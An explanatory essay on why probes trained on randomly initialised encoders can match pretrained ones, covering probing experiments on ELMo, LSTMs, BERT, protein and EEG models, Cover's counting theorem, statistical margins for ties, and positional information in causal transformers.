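# What it means when a random encoder matches a pretrained one

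## What is compared when a random encoder matches a pretrained one?

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal states carry. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal states, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the inputs from those states. If the probe predicts well, the states carry information about the property. As a check, the researcher repeats the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Sometimes the probe does about as well on the random copy. People tend to read a high probe score as a sign that the network learned the property in training, but the random copy has had no training.

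### Encoders and probes

One property of a word is its part of speech, such as noun, verb or determiner. In "The children watch the play", "watch" is a verb and "play" is a noun, but each can be either in other sentences. A person tells which it is by looking at the neighbouring words.

An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input such as a sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each, called the token embedding. "Play" has the same embedding in "the play" and "they play", so the embedding alone can't distinguish the noun from the verb. The encoder's layers then adjust each token's vector based on the others. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes a weighted average of the surrounding tokens' vectors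 for each token, a step called attention, and adds the result to the token's own vector. It then passes each vector separately through a small network. After one layer, the vector for "play" contains some information about the "the" before it. BERT-base, a much-studied encoder from 2018, has twelve such layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Many of the early experiments used an older design, the LSTM, which processes the sentence one word at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next.

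The weights are the numbers in the embedding table and the factors by which the layers mix and rescale vectors. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what operation each performs and which vectors feed into which. Pretraining changes the weights but not the architecture. It is a long first round of training in which an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network at a task for which plain text supplies the answers, such as predicting the next word. Nobody labels nouns for this training, so if a probe can pick out nouns afterwards, the natural inference is that the network learned the distinction on its own.

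A probe is a small classifier or regressor. A part-of-speech probe, for example, takes the vector for "play" and gives a probability for each possible tag. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples while keeping the encoder's weights frozen. A good score shows that the property is decodable, meaning that this probe can predict it from these vectors. The score does not show whether the network itself uses the property.

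### The comparison, step by step

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared ELMo, an LSTM language model, with a random counterpart. They froze both encoders and ran about 116,000 sentences through each, with every word labelled with one of 48 part-of-speech tags. They then trained two probes of identical design, one on each set of vectors, and scored them on about 212,000 words from sentences not used in training. The probes need the same design because a stronger probe could produce a difference by itself, and they need new test sentences because a large enough probe can memorise its training examples.

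The probe tagged 97.8% of the words correctly using vectors from ELMo's first layer, 95.7% using those from its random counterpart, and 91.3% using the embeddings alone. Random layers therefore provided 4.4 of the 6.5 points that the pretrained layer gained over the embeddings. The remaining gap of 2.1 points looks small, but the probe made nearly twice as many mistakes with the random counterpart, roughly 9,100 compared with 4,700. Whether the two encoders match depends on how large a difference one is willing to ignore.

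### What "random" covers

The random encoder in that experiment was only partly random, since it kept ELMo's trained embeddings. Voita and Titov took the set-up from Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019). *What do you learn from context?*, the 2019 paper, replaced all weights above the embeddings with random orthonormal matrices, which can change a vector's direction but not its length. Other researchers randomise all the weights, including the embeddings, as in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018).

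Whether the random encoder keeps trained word embeddings changes what a tie can show. Trained embeddings may already place words that behave alike near one another. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that pretrained word embeddings, rather than the task on which an encoder was trained, contributed considerably to what their probes could decode. So when the embeddings are trained, a tie concerns only the layers above them. Pretraining may still have taught the network a good deal about nouns and verbs that is stored in the embeddings. Only a tie with a fully random encoder calls the whole of pretraining into question.

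Random encoders also differ in how their weights are drawn. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) draws the weights of its random LSTM uniformly from a range that narrows as the layer widens, a common way to initialize networks for training. Using a wider range or orthonormal matrices gives a different population of random networks, and a pretrained encoder matched by one population may not be matched by another.

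Random networks with a trained read-out are old; Wieting and Kiela trace them to perceptrons of the early 1960s. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers were surprised by how close they came to the trained encoders of the day. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) tested sentence encoders on spotting whether a sentence contained a substituted word. An LSTM with random weights over pretrained embeddings scored 73.3%, and six of its seven trained versions scored between 73.2% and 73.6%. The paper concluded that the architecture must "encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". Zhang and Bowman's fully random LSTMs came within a few points of the best trained model on part of speech, and in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019) a random encoder scored higher than BERT on question words and on articles.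 The comparison has since spread well beyond sentence encoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's states into many separate features, and in many settings got similar quality scores from trained and random transformers. In 2026, *Deep Learning for BioImaging* applied it to cell images, and A S, Ranasinghe and Tam applied it to a network that designs molecules in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*. Random encoders do not always match trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used the same feature-finding procedure on three recent language models and a random copy of each, and the copies scored clearly lower (0.608 against 0.801 for Qwen 3.5-4B).

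### Three explanations of a tie

Each of the usual explanations is a claim about what would have happened if something had been otherwise.

- Never learned: without pretraining, the probe would have scored the same.
- Architecture-supplied: with nearly any other weights in the same architecture, the probe would have scored the same.
- Probe-constructed: with the raw input in place of the encoder's vectors, the probe would have scored the same, because the probe computed or memorised the property itself.

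Let S(w) be the probe's score on vectors from the architecture with weights w, and let S(input) be its score without any network. Let w* be the pretrained weights and w₀ the random weights from which training began. Then "never learned" amounts to S(w*) ≈ S(w₀), "architecture-supplied" to S(w) ≈ S(w*) for nearly all w, and "probe-constructed" to S(input) ≈ S(w*), where ≈ means "within the margin".

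If nearly all weights give the same score, the starting weights almost certainly do too, so training did not raise the score on a property that the architecture supplies. The reverse does not follow, because the starting weights may have been a lucky draw that most others would not match. A property can also be "probe-constructed" without either of the other two claims being true. The raw input might be enough for the probe, but a random encoder might garble it while the pretrained one passes it on intact, in which case the two encoders would not tie.

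All three claims can also be true together. Suppose a random layer mixes some of "the" into the vector for "play", and the probe learns from labelled examples that this mixture goes with nouns. Then training the encoder added nothing to the score, almost any weights would have done the mixing, and a probe given the two words directly would have identified the noun without the encoder. These claims are compatible because "never learned" is about what training added, which is a difference between two networks, while the other two are about where the score came from, which can be asked about the random network alone.

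The comparison depends heavily on what the probe receives as "raw input". A probe given only the word "play" cannot use the words around it. Tenney and colleagues therefore gave their probe the embeddings of the word and its immediate neighbours, without an encoder. Averaged over their labelling tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between the word embeddings alone and full ELMo. Including two words on either side closed 79%, while the random version of ELMo closed less than 30%. Anyone who tests "probe-constructed" against single words only will therefore credit the encoder with work that a probe can do from the neighbouring words.

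Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) ran a version of all three comparisons in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, using models for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They probed six pretrained encoders, a fully random twin of each, and a baseline called band power, which is the strength of the signal in five frequency bands, computed without any network. In emotion recognition, the random twin equalled or beat the pretrained encoder for three of the six models, and band power beat all six, so simple features of the input were enough to reach the score without the training or the architecture. In sleep staging, five pretrained encoders beat band power, but for three of those five the random twin did better still. Pretraining brought no gain for those three, but band power does not account for their scores either. This suggests that the architecture does something to the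 signal that raises the scores, though only to the extent that band power is a fair stand-in for everything a probe could get from the raw recording.

### Margins and seeds

A random encoder's weights depend on the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so its score varies from one seed to another. When Jeon and colleagues drew the same random encoder twice, the two scores differed by 0.030 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the worst case, one draw scored 0.857 and the other 0.741. A pretrained encoder scoring 0.85 would have roughly tied with the first draw and beaten the second by about 0.11.

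*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on one diagnostic task the pretrained encoder BIOT scored 0.836 and its random counterpart 0.835. This near-tie rests on a single random draw, and the gap of 0.001 is much smaller than the usual difference between draws in the other study. A second draw could well have put either encoder ahead by several hundredths.

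Training the probe also adds variation, because it too starts from random numbers. Voita and Titov compared two layers of the same pretrained ELMo and got 97.48 and 97.31 with one seed but 97.38 and 97.48 with another, which reversed the layers' ranking. Repeating the probe's training does not make up for having only one random encoder. "Several seeds" can also mean different things. In the EEG comparison, a new seed meant a new data split on some tasks and only a new random network on others. Anyone reporting a tie should say which of these varied.

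An average can also make two encoders look tied when they differ on individual tasks, so a claim about one property should rest on the score for that property. Wieting and Kiela compared their best random encoder with SkipThought, a trained sentence encoder, on ten tasks, and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower on average. The differences on individual tasks ranged from 3.1 points in SkipThought's favour, on product reviews, to 5.5 points against it, on judging how similar two sentences are. SkipThought also used older word embeddings, which Wieting and Kiela concede is not quite fair to it.

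The most common mistake is to treat a failure to find a difference as a finding that there is none. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured how well networks' internal states line up with recordings of people's brains during language processing. On one set of recordings, networks trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.092. Because the study ran twelve such tests, it applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each, and the difference was then not statistically significant. The best estimate is still a gain of 0.057, and the interval excludes zero, so the result does not show that the trained and random networks were equal. On the same recordings, the interval for the difference between story-trained and code-trained networks was narrower, from 0.046 to 0.060, which suggests that most of the uncertainty in the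 first comparison came from differences among the random networks.

To establish a tie one has to turn the question round. The researcher states in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then asks whether the whole interval lies inside that margin. If it lies wholly outside, the encoders differ. If it straddles the edge, the experiment has not decided. Here are three comparisons from the same study under two margins, which serve only as illustrations:

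| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Margin 0.05 | Margin 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories minus random, Pereira-243 recordings | +0.057 | 0.022 to 0.092 | undecided | differ |
| Code minus random, Pereira-243 recordings | +0.004 | −0.032 to 0.040 | tie | undecided |
| Stories minus random, Blank2014 recordings | +0.014 | 0.003 to 0.025 | tie | undecided |

In the Blank2014 row, the interval excludes zero, so before the correction there is evidence of a real difference, but the difference is small enough to count as a tie with a margin of 0.05. Whether that margin is sensible depends on the subject being studied and can't be settled by statistics. For part of speech, someone who regards three points of accuracy as negligible will call ELMo and its random counterpart tied at 97.8 and 95.7, provided that further random draws agree. Someone who compares error rates will not, because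 the random encoder makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

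## How can a probe build a property out of random features?

Even when the encoder is random, the probe on top of it is trained. In the ELMo comparison, the probe was trained on about 116,000 tagged sentences. Random layers erase very little of the information in their input, so most regularities that link those sentences to their tags were still available to the probe.

### What random weights keep

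Let X be a sentence, Y the tag of one of its words, and f(X) the vectors that an encoder computes from the sentence. Information theory measures how much X reveals about Y by their mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees anything, counted in bits. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after one has seen X. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no computation on X can add information about Y:

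I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

The two sides are equal when f maps distinct inputs to distinct vectors, because one could then in principle look up which input produced a given vector.

Random weights almost always meet that condition. Suppose a layer multiplies two different inputs, x and x′, by a random matrix W. The outputs are the same only if W(x − x′) = 0, which requires every row of W to be exactly perpendicular to x − x′. If the weights are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of that is zero. The probability that it happens for even one pair among all possible sentences is also zero, because there are only countably many pairs. This holds even if the layer is narrower than its input. The squashing functions in an LSTM are also one-to-one. The ReLU function, common in other networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and can merge two inputs, but only if every unit in the layer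 comes out negative for both, which is very rare in a layer of hundreds of units.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence its own vector, and applied the inequality in both directions. Going from the sentence to the vectors can't add information about the tags, and neither can going back from the vectors to the sentence, so both must contain the same amount. Their defence of the assumption also covers random encoders, because even vectors drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution would all differ with probability one. A random encoder and a pretrained one therefore have the same mutual information with the tags. Mutual information can't show what an encoder knows, because it measures a property of the language, which is how far a sentence determines the tags of its words.

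A probe's score can understate how much information the vectors contain. In the same paper, Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. BERT's vectors identify the word and also carry its context, so in theory they are at least as informative as fastText's. But the probe did clearly worse with BERT in five of the languages. For Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the limited training data, from which the probe could not learn to recover everything in the vectors. They urged researchers to study "ease of extraction" rather than the amount of information, and left its definition to others. If random and pretrained encoders differ, they differ in how much a given probe can learn from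 a given number of examples.

### Storing a table of words in random vectors

The simplest case is a random embedding table, which uses no context. Each of V words starts as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying word i's one-hot vector by a random matrix W with d rows gives the i-th column of W, so the word's new vector is d random numbers.

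A linear probe computes one score per tag, each a weighted sum of the d numbers, and picks the tag with the highest score. Its weights form a matrix A with one row per tag, and the desired scores form a table T with one row per tag and one column per word. The probe reproduces the table if AW = T. If V is no larger than d, the columns of W are linearly independent with probability one, and A = T(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ solves the equation exactly for every T, whatever labels it holds.

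Take three words and a width of three, with round numbers for the random vectors. The weights (−2, 1, −1) for determiner, (−2, 1, 0) for noun and (3, −1, 1) for verb give these scores:

| Word | Random vector | Determiner | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 2, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| child | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sings | (1, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog (not in the training data) | (1, 0, 1) | −3 | −2 | 4 |

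The probe tags all three of its training words correctly. With its noun and verb weights swapped, it would tag "child" as a verb and "sings" as a noun, and fit swapped labels equally well. All the grammar came from the labels, because nothing in the vectors makes the correct tags easier to fit than the swapped ones.

The fourth row shows what happens when the vocabulary exceeds the width. Three dimensions allow only three independent vectors, so the vector for "dog" is a combination of the others: 4 × sings − 3 × the − 2 × child. Any linear probe's score for "dog" is the same combination of its scores for the other three words. A simpler probe outputs yes or no according to the sign of one score. If it outputs yes for "sings" and no for "the" and "child", all three terms in the score for "dog" are positive, so it must output yes for "dog" too. This probe can produce 14 of the 16 ways to divide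 four words into yes and no. It cannot pick out "sings" alone, or everything except "sings". Adding a constant term to the probe would act as one more dimension and make those two divisions possible, but with a fifth word some divisions would again be impossible.

### Cover's count

The example is an instance of a general formula. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many yes/no labellings of N vectors a linear rule with d weights can reproduce, and he developed the result in the better-known *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications* (1965). The count is

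C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

on the condition that no d of the vectors are linearly dependent, which random vectors satisfy. For N = 4 and d = 3 it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

Orhan (2014) derives the sum in a few lines in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The derivation adds one vector to N labelled vectors. For some labellings, a dividing plane can pass exactly through the new vector. Nudging the plane slightly then puts the vector on either side, so each of these labellings becomes two. Every other labelling allows only one label for the new vector, so it remains one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N, d−1) labellings become two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating the step gives the sum.

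The rule can reproduce every labelling up to N = d, and exactly half of them at N = 2d. The change is abrupt for large d. The figures for d = 768, the width of BERT-base, illustrate this and are calculated from the formula and Orhan's approximation to it.

| Training vectors N | Share of labellings that a linear rule with 768 weights can fit |
|---|---|
| 768 | 100% |
| 1,450 | 98.8% |
| 1,500 | 82% |
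| 1,536 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 5.5% |
| 1,700 | less than 0.01% |

With fewer than about 1,450 distinct vectors, a linear probe would almost surely fit even random labels, so a perfect fit on the training set is no evidence of anything. According to *curse of dimensionality* on 37steps, Cover's curve gave rise to the rule of thumb that a classifier should have at most half as many features as examples.

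A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, far more than 1,536, so a linear probe of this width could not store random tags for all of them. But many probes are not linear. Cover extended the count to any family of surfaces whose equation is linear in its coefficients. A quadratic surface in 768 dimensions has 296,065 coefficients, which raises the threshold to about 592,000 vectors. The formula does not cover the small neural networks that researchers often use as probes, but Voita and Titov tested one directly. They gave each word type a random tag and trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's embedding layer. It got 96.3% of the random tags right and 93.7% of the real ones. The random tags were easier because each word had only one, whereas the real tag of "play" varies with the sentence. No encoder could have learned tags that the experimenters made up afterwards,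 so the probe itself had stored which tag went with which word.

### From stored words to new ones

Cover's count of the labellings a probe can fit does not explain the 96.3%, because that score is on test sentences and the count applies only to training vectors. Cover called a new vector ambiguous if some of the planes that fit the training labels would put it on one side and some on the other. With 1,536 training vectors in 768 dimensions, his formula makes about 96% of new vectors ambiguous. With 3,072 training vectors, about a third are still ambiguous. The same width that makes the training labels easy to fit leaves the labels of these new vectors undetermined. In the example above, the probe labelled "dog" a verb only because of where its random vector happened to lie.

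One way a probe can succeed on test data is by reusing what it memorised about words it saw in training. A word's vector in a random embedding table is the same every time the word occurs, so the answer the probe learned for it still applies. Most words in running text are repeats, which is how a memorised table of random tags could score 96.3% on new sentences.

The other is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have the same label and the encoder keeps them close together. A random matrix does this fairly well. If its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/d, then (Wx)·(Wx′) equals x·x′ on average over draws of W. A single draw therefore roughly preserves the similarities between inputs, with an error that shrinks as d grows. How much this helps depends on the inputs. One-hot vectors are all equally dissimilar, so what the probe learned from its training words doesn't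 help it label a new one. Trained embeddings already put "dog" near "cat", and random layers on top of them keep the two close.

A probe can use context in the same way. The state of an LSTM with small random weights is roughly a sum of random projections of the current word and its neighbours. A linear probe's score on a sum is the sum of its scores on the parts, so the probe can hold one table of scores for the current word and another for the word before it. For example, "play" might score equally as noun and verb in the first table. In the second, "the" might add to the noun score and "they" to the verb score, which lets the probe tell the two uses of "play" apart.

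### Tagging from an untrained LSTM

The best-known demonstration dates from 2018, when LSTMs were still the standard encoders for language. Zhang and Bowman drew all the weights of a two-layer LSTM, embeddings included, uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 and set its biases to zero. With numbers this small, the gates that control how much of its state an LSTM keeps should sit near one half, so the trace of earlier words fades by about half at each step but does not vanish. The probe was a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It learned 45 part-of-speech tags from newspaper text, first from all the training sentences, then from a tenth of them, then from a hundredth. The percentages of correct tags were as follows:

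| Probe's training data | Each word's most frequent tag | Random embeddings | Random LSTM, first layer | Trained embeddings | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 89.7 | 94.8 |

A second random network scored within 0.4 points of the first throughout. The column for each word's most frequent tag uses no network, only a look-up table built from the training data. Its score is an input floor, meaning a score that simple features of the input reach by themselves. With all the data, the probe on random embeddings scored within 0.3 points of this floor, as we would expect if it had rebuilt the look-up table from random vectors. The first random layer added 3.5 points, presumably from information about the neighbouring words.

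With a hundredth of the data, the random LSTM fell 20 points behind the best trained one, and below both the floor and its own embeddings. The mixing that had helped now hurt, because the LSTM's states give each occurrence of a word a different vector, depending on its neighbours, and with few examples the probe can't learn which part of the vector stays constant. The gap also widened for supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels for a word's role in the sentence structure. The random LSTM trailed by about 8 points with all the data and by about 22 with a hundredth of it, when it dropped just below the floor but stayed above its own embeddings.

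Zhang and Bowman did not score unseen words separately, but the two embedding columns come close to such a test. Trained and random embeddings were nearly level with all the data, at 90.6 and 90.2. With 1% of the data, when many test words would have been new to the probe, they were more than ten points apart. A trained embedding places an unseen word near familiar words of the same class, while a random embedding could place it anywhere. Trained embeddings help in the same way with words the probe had seen only once or twice, so some of the gap may come from those words.

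Zhang and Bowman proposed that the probe recovers the neighbouring words from the random state and memorises which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to use a single state to identify the word a few places away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. The random LSTMs did better than every trained one at this task. The trained encoders were better at tagging even though they kept less of the exact wording, which is good evidence that their advantage did not come from a more faithful copy of the sentence. This also fits the data-processing argument, since training can make an encoder discard information but cannot make it add any.

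### Random protein encoders

Biologists ran into the same puzzle three years later. In *Random Embeddings and Linear Regression can Predict Protein Function*, Lu, Lu and Moses (2021) compared three encoders, each pretrained on millions of protein sequences, with copies that had random weights. The largest, ProtBert, had 420 million weights and had taken 23.5 days to pretrain on 1,024 processors. They fitted linear regressions to the encoders' outputs for 14 tasks, such as predicting the brightness of a fluorescent protein. The random copies did about as well as the pretrained encoders on many of the tasks. A regression on a one-hot list of the amino acid at each position, with no encoder, beat all three pretrained encoders on two sets of brightness tests.

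Lu and colleagues explained the success of random encoders with Cover's theorem, under which a linear model is more likely to be able to separate the data as the number of dimensions grows. To support this, they varied the width of a plain random network. On 212 variants of PETase, an enzyme that breaks down plastic, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.25 at width 2 to 0.78 at width 64 and 0.79 at width 2,048.

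The trend is real, but Cover's theorem is the wrong explanation for it. The training set had 160 proteins, and a linear regression with 160 dimensions can fit any values for them. If that fitting power explained the test score, the gains should have come around width 160. But they were nearly complete by width 64, and going from 64 to 2,048 added only 0.01. On one of the brightness tests, the correlation never passed 0.11, even at width 2,048, where the regression had just as much fitting power. Smoothness is a likelier explanation. Sequences that differ in few positions tend to behave alike, and the proteins in such a set are largely variants of one another. A wider random layer preserves those similarities more accurately, which helps until accuracy no longer limits the score.

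A random copy of CPCProt, 512 numbers wide, outperformed both the plain random network and a random ProtBert, each 1,024 wide, so width did not determine which random encoder was best either. Lu and colleagues suspected that CPCProt did better because of its convolutional design, which picks up short local patterns in the sequence. If they were right, the architecture accounts for part of the random encoder's performance.

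### Neighbouring words in pretrained vectors

If a probe can tag words from a random encoder by reading off their neighbours, it might be doing the same with a pretrained one. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that BERT's word vectors contain information about neighbouring words, so a probe that receives one vector at a time can still draw on the rest of the sentence, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. They trained a small probe, with 64 hidden units, to name a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone, with 8,282 possible answers. From BERT's third layer it named the next word correctly 62% of the time, and from the second layer the previous word 51% of the time. Its best score for words three places away was still 15%. From BERT's embedding layer, where a vector holds no context, it scored only 6% to 12%,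 depending on the distance.

They then stated their context-only hypothesis, which is that the probe's only source of information is the identity of the neighbouring words. Anyone who claims that the vectors contain linguistic structure should first be able to reject this hypothesis, and they thought no published baseline made that possible. Random word embeddings and random tags test only how well a probe memorises. A random encoder is a stronger control because it mixes in context, but a pretrained encoder that beats it may simply compress the same context better.

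Zhang and Bowman's results are evidence against the literal form of the hypothesis. The trained LSTMs were better than the untrained ones at predicting tags but worse at identifying exact neighbours, so word identities alone cannot explain their lead. A looser version is still possible, in which a vector might record that the previous word was a determiner without recording which one. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that for many tasks a similar word is nearly as useful as the exact one. Whether "some determiner came before" counts as context or grammar partly depends on how the terms are defined. Pimentel and colleagues would not make the distinction, since in their account a probe that learns the task is also extracting the structure. They also object to treating memorisation as a fault, because people learn words by memorising them. This is a fair point about language, but it doesn't help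 establish what pretraining added if the probe did the memorising instead of the encoder.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also warn that limiting the probe's training data may not settle the matter. When they trained a probe to label grammatical relations between pairs of words, BERT's embedding layer beat its sixth layer up to about 1,000 training examples, after which the sixth layer pulled ahead. In Zhang and Bowman's smallest setting, which still has thousands of words, the trained LSTM's upper layers were already well ahead of its embeddings. The ranking can therefore depend on how much training data is left. Kunz and Kuhlmann also doubled the length of ELMo's word embeddings by joining each one to a copy of itself. This added no information, yet the embeddings overtook ELMo's first layer early in training. With full training, the doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the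 first layer won with 85.7%.

### Whether a linear probe is too weak to construct anything

Many researchers address this by keeping the probe linear. *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a linear probe can only read out simple directions in the vectors, while a nonlinear one can combine features into new concepts. Success with a nonlinear probe would then show only that the probe can compute the property from information in the network, not that the network represents the property itself.

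The derivation with random vectors contradicts the strong form of this claim. A linear probe on random vectors reproduced any table of tags with no more entries than the layer's width. Each tag did have a direction to read out, but only because random vectors in enough dimensions have such a direction for every labelling. The protein results are a practical case, since their probe was a linear regression.

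The weaker form is better supported. With more than 2d distinct vectors, a linear probe can fit almost no random labelling perfectly, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words is well past that threshold for any encoder discussed here. A linear probe that tags such a vocabulary accurately must therefore be using some regularity in the vectors, not just memorizing arbitrary labels, though that regularity may already have been in the input.

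The argument has another gap, because a linear probe on a random encoder does not need to combine features itself. Take two features of the input, each 0 or 1, and a property that holds when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe on the raw features can detect this property, because for any weights and constant, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first two scores therefore can't both be negative while the other two are both positive. Now add a single ReLU unit h that outputs the sum of the features minus 1, or zero if that is negative. It outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other three inputs. A linear probe on the features and h can then compute the sum of the features minus 2h, which equals 1 when the property holds and 0 otherwise. The unit doesn't have to be trained, because a wide random layer contains many units that bend at different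 places, and a linear probe can compute the property from a weighted sum of them.

In that case the probe reads out a direction, as the reply requires, and the combining happens inside the encoder, but the encoder's weights are still random. The probe's labels determine which combination it reads out, and the bend in the ReLU makes that combination possible. Using a linear probe therefore limits how much the probe itself can compute, but it does not show that training put the property in the encoder.

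## What can an architecture supply before any training?

The bend in a random ReLU unit comes from the architecture, so an architecture can raise a probe's score before any training. Researchers also use "architectural bias" to mean what a network tends to learn once training starts.

### Two senses of architectural bias

The first sense concerns the vectors a network produces at initialisation, when its weights are random, before training on any data. In this sense, an architecture is biased towards word position if a probe can predict position from the vectors of almost any randomly initialised copy.

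In the second sense, an architecture is biased towards smooth functions if training usually arrives at a setting of the weights that computes a smooth function. Many settings usually fit the same training data but give different outputs for new inputs. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds. They write that the amount of data a network needs is one clear sign of its inductive bias. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, learn to classify images from fewer examples than networks without that structure.

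An architecture can be biased in what it preserves with random weights and in what it tends to learn. Probing a random encoder measures only the first bias, because the weights are frozen at w₀ and the score S(w₀) cannot depend on where training would have moved them. Neither bias implies the other. A random network may preserve a property that training soon discards, and a probe may fail to recover a property that the network would learn from a hundred examples. The claim that some architectures favour hierarchical grammar, for example, concerns what they learn, so probing an untrained copy cannot settle it.

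### Word position without position embeddings

Word position is the clearest case of the first kind, because we can calculate how it gets into the vectors. Attention computes a weighted average, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Most transformers therefore add a position embedding to each token, a vector that stands for "first", "second" and so on. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied a causal transformer without these embeddings. In a causal transformer, the kind behind GPT, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

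In each attention head, token m gets a score for every token n that it may attend to. The score is the dot product of random projections of the two tokens' vectors, divided by a constant. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Chi and colleagues used vectors of d = 768 numbers, H = 12 heads, and random weights with a standard deviation of σ = 0.02. They showed that the scores have a variance of d²σ⁴/H, or about 0.0079, so their standard deviation is about 0.09. A score one standard deviation above the average raises a token's weight by only about 9%. Attention is therefore nearly uniform, and token m receives roughly the average of the vectors from the m tokens it may attend to.

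Suppose each number in those vectors has mean zero and variance s², independently of the others. The sum of m such numbers has variance ms², and dividing the sum by m divides the variance by m², so the average has variance s²/m. With s² = 1, the variance is 0.25 at position 4 and 0.01 at position 100.

In the actual network, the attention layer multiplies its input by two random matrices, and each multiplies the variance by dσ² = 0.307. The output at position m then has variance d²σ⁴/m, or about 0.0944/m:

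| Position | Variance if s² = 1 | Variance of the attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.0236 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00094 |

The spread of the 768 numbers in a single vector therefore indicates the token's position. A variance estimated from 768 independent numbers is typically off by about 5%. Moving from position 4 to position 5 lowers the variance by 20%, which such an estimate can detect, but moving from 100 to 101 lowers it by only 1%, less than the typical error. This agrees with Chi and colleagues' remark that later positions should be harder to predict.

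Layer normalisation seems to spoil the argument. This standard step shifts and rescales every vector so that its numbers have mean zero and variance one, which erases the difference in overall spread. Chi and colleagues showed that a fainter trace survives in the individual coordinates. The layer first adds the attention output to the token's own vector, whose numbers have variance σ². Because the matrices are random, they amplify the average of the earlier tokens a little more in some coordinates than in others. If a coordinate amplifies its variance by c times the usual factor, its variance after normalisation is

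(m + 236c) / (m + 236)

where 236 is d²σ². For c = 1.1 this gives 1.098 at position 4 and 1.070 at position 100. The 25-fold difference has shrunk to under 3%, so a probe has to pool many coordinates to use it.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) proposes another signal, the similarity of nearby embeddings. The averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 vectors, so their cosine similarity is about 0.995, compared with about 0.2 for positions 4 and 100. Normalisation largely preserves this signal because rescaling a vector does not change its direction. A later attention layer can compare neighbouring embeddings, but a probe that receives one vector at a time cannot.

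Chi and colleagues also tested this by feeding a frozen random transformer sequences of 512 random vectors in place of words, so that no pattern of word order could help. They then trained a small probe to predict each vector's position. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128 positions. The probe recovered position information from the random network, and its accuracy rose with the number of layers.

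The causal restriction makes this possible. In BERT, every token attends to the whole sequence, so all positions average the same number of vectors and have the same variance. Without position embeddings, shuffling BERT's input only reorders its output vectors, whatever the weights.

The result holds for a wide range of random weights. The variance calculation assumes only that the weights are independent, with mean zero and finite variance. In simulations, the variance fell with position even at σ = 0.2, where attention is far from uniform. The result depends more on the inputs. If a sentence is one word repeated, every average equals the same vector and no position is decodable. Real text lies between that extreme and the random vectors Chi and colleagues used.

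They also pretrained such a transformer on web text. Its lowest layer still had nearly uniform attention and falling variance, while the higher layers departed from this pattern. They suggest that the higher layers come to rely more on meaning, which would explain why earlier researchers found position harder to predict from those layers.

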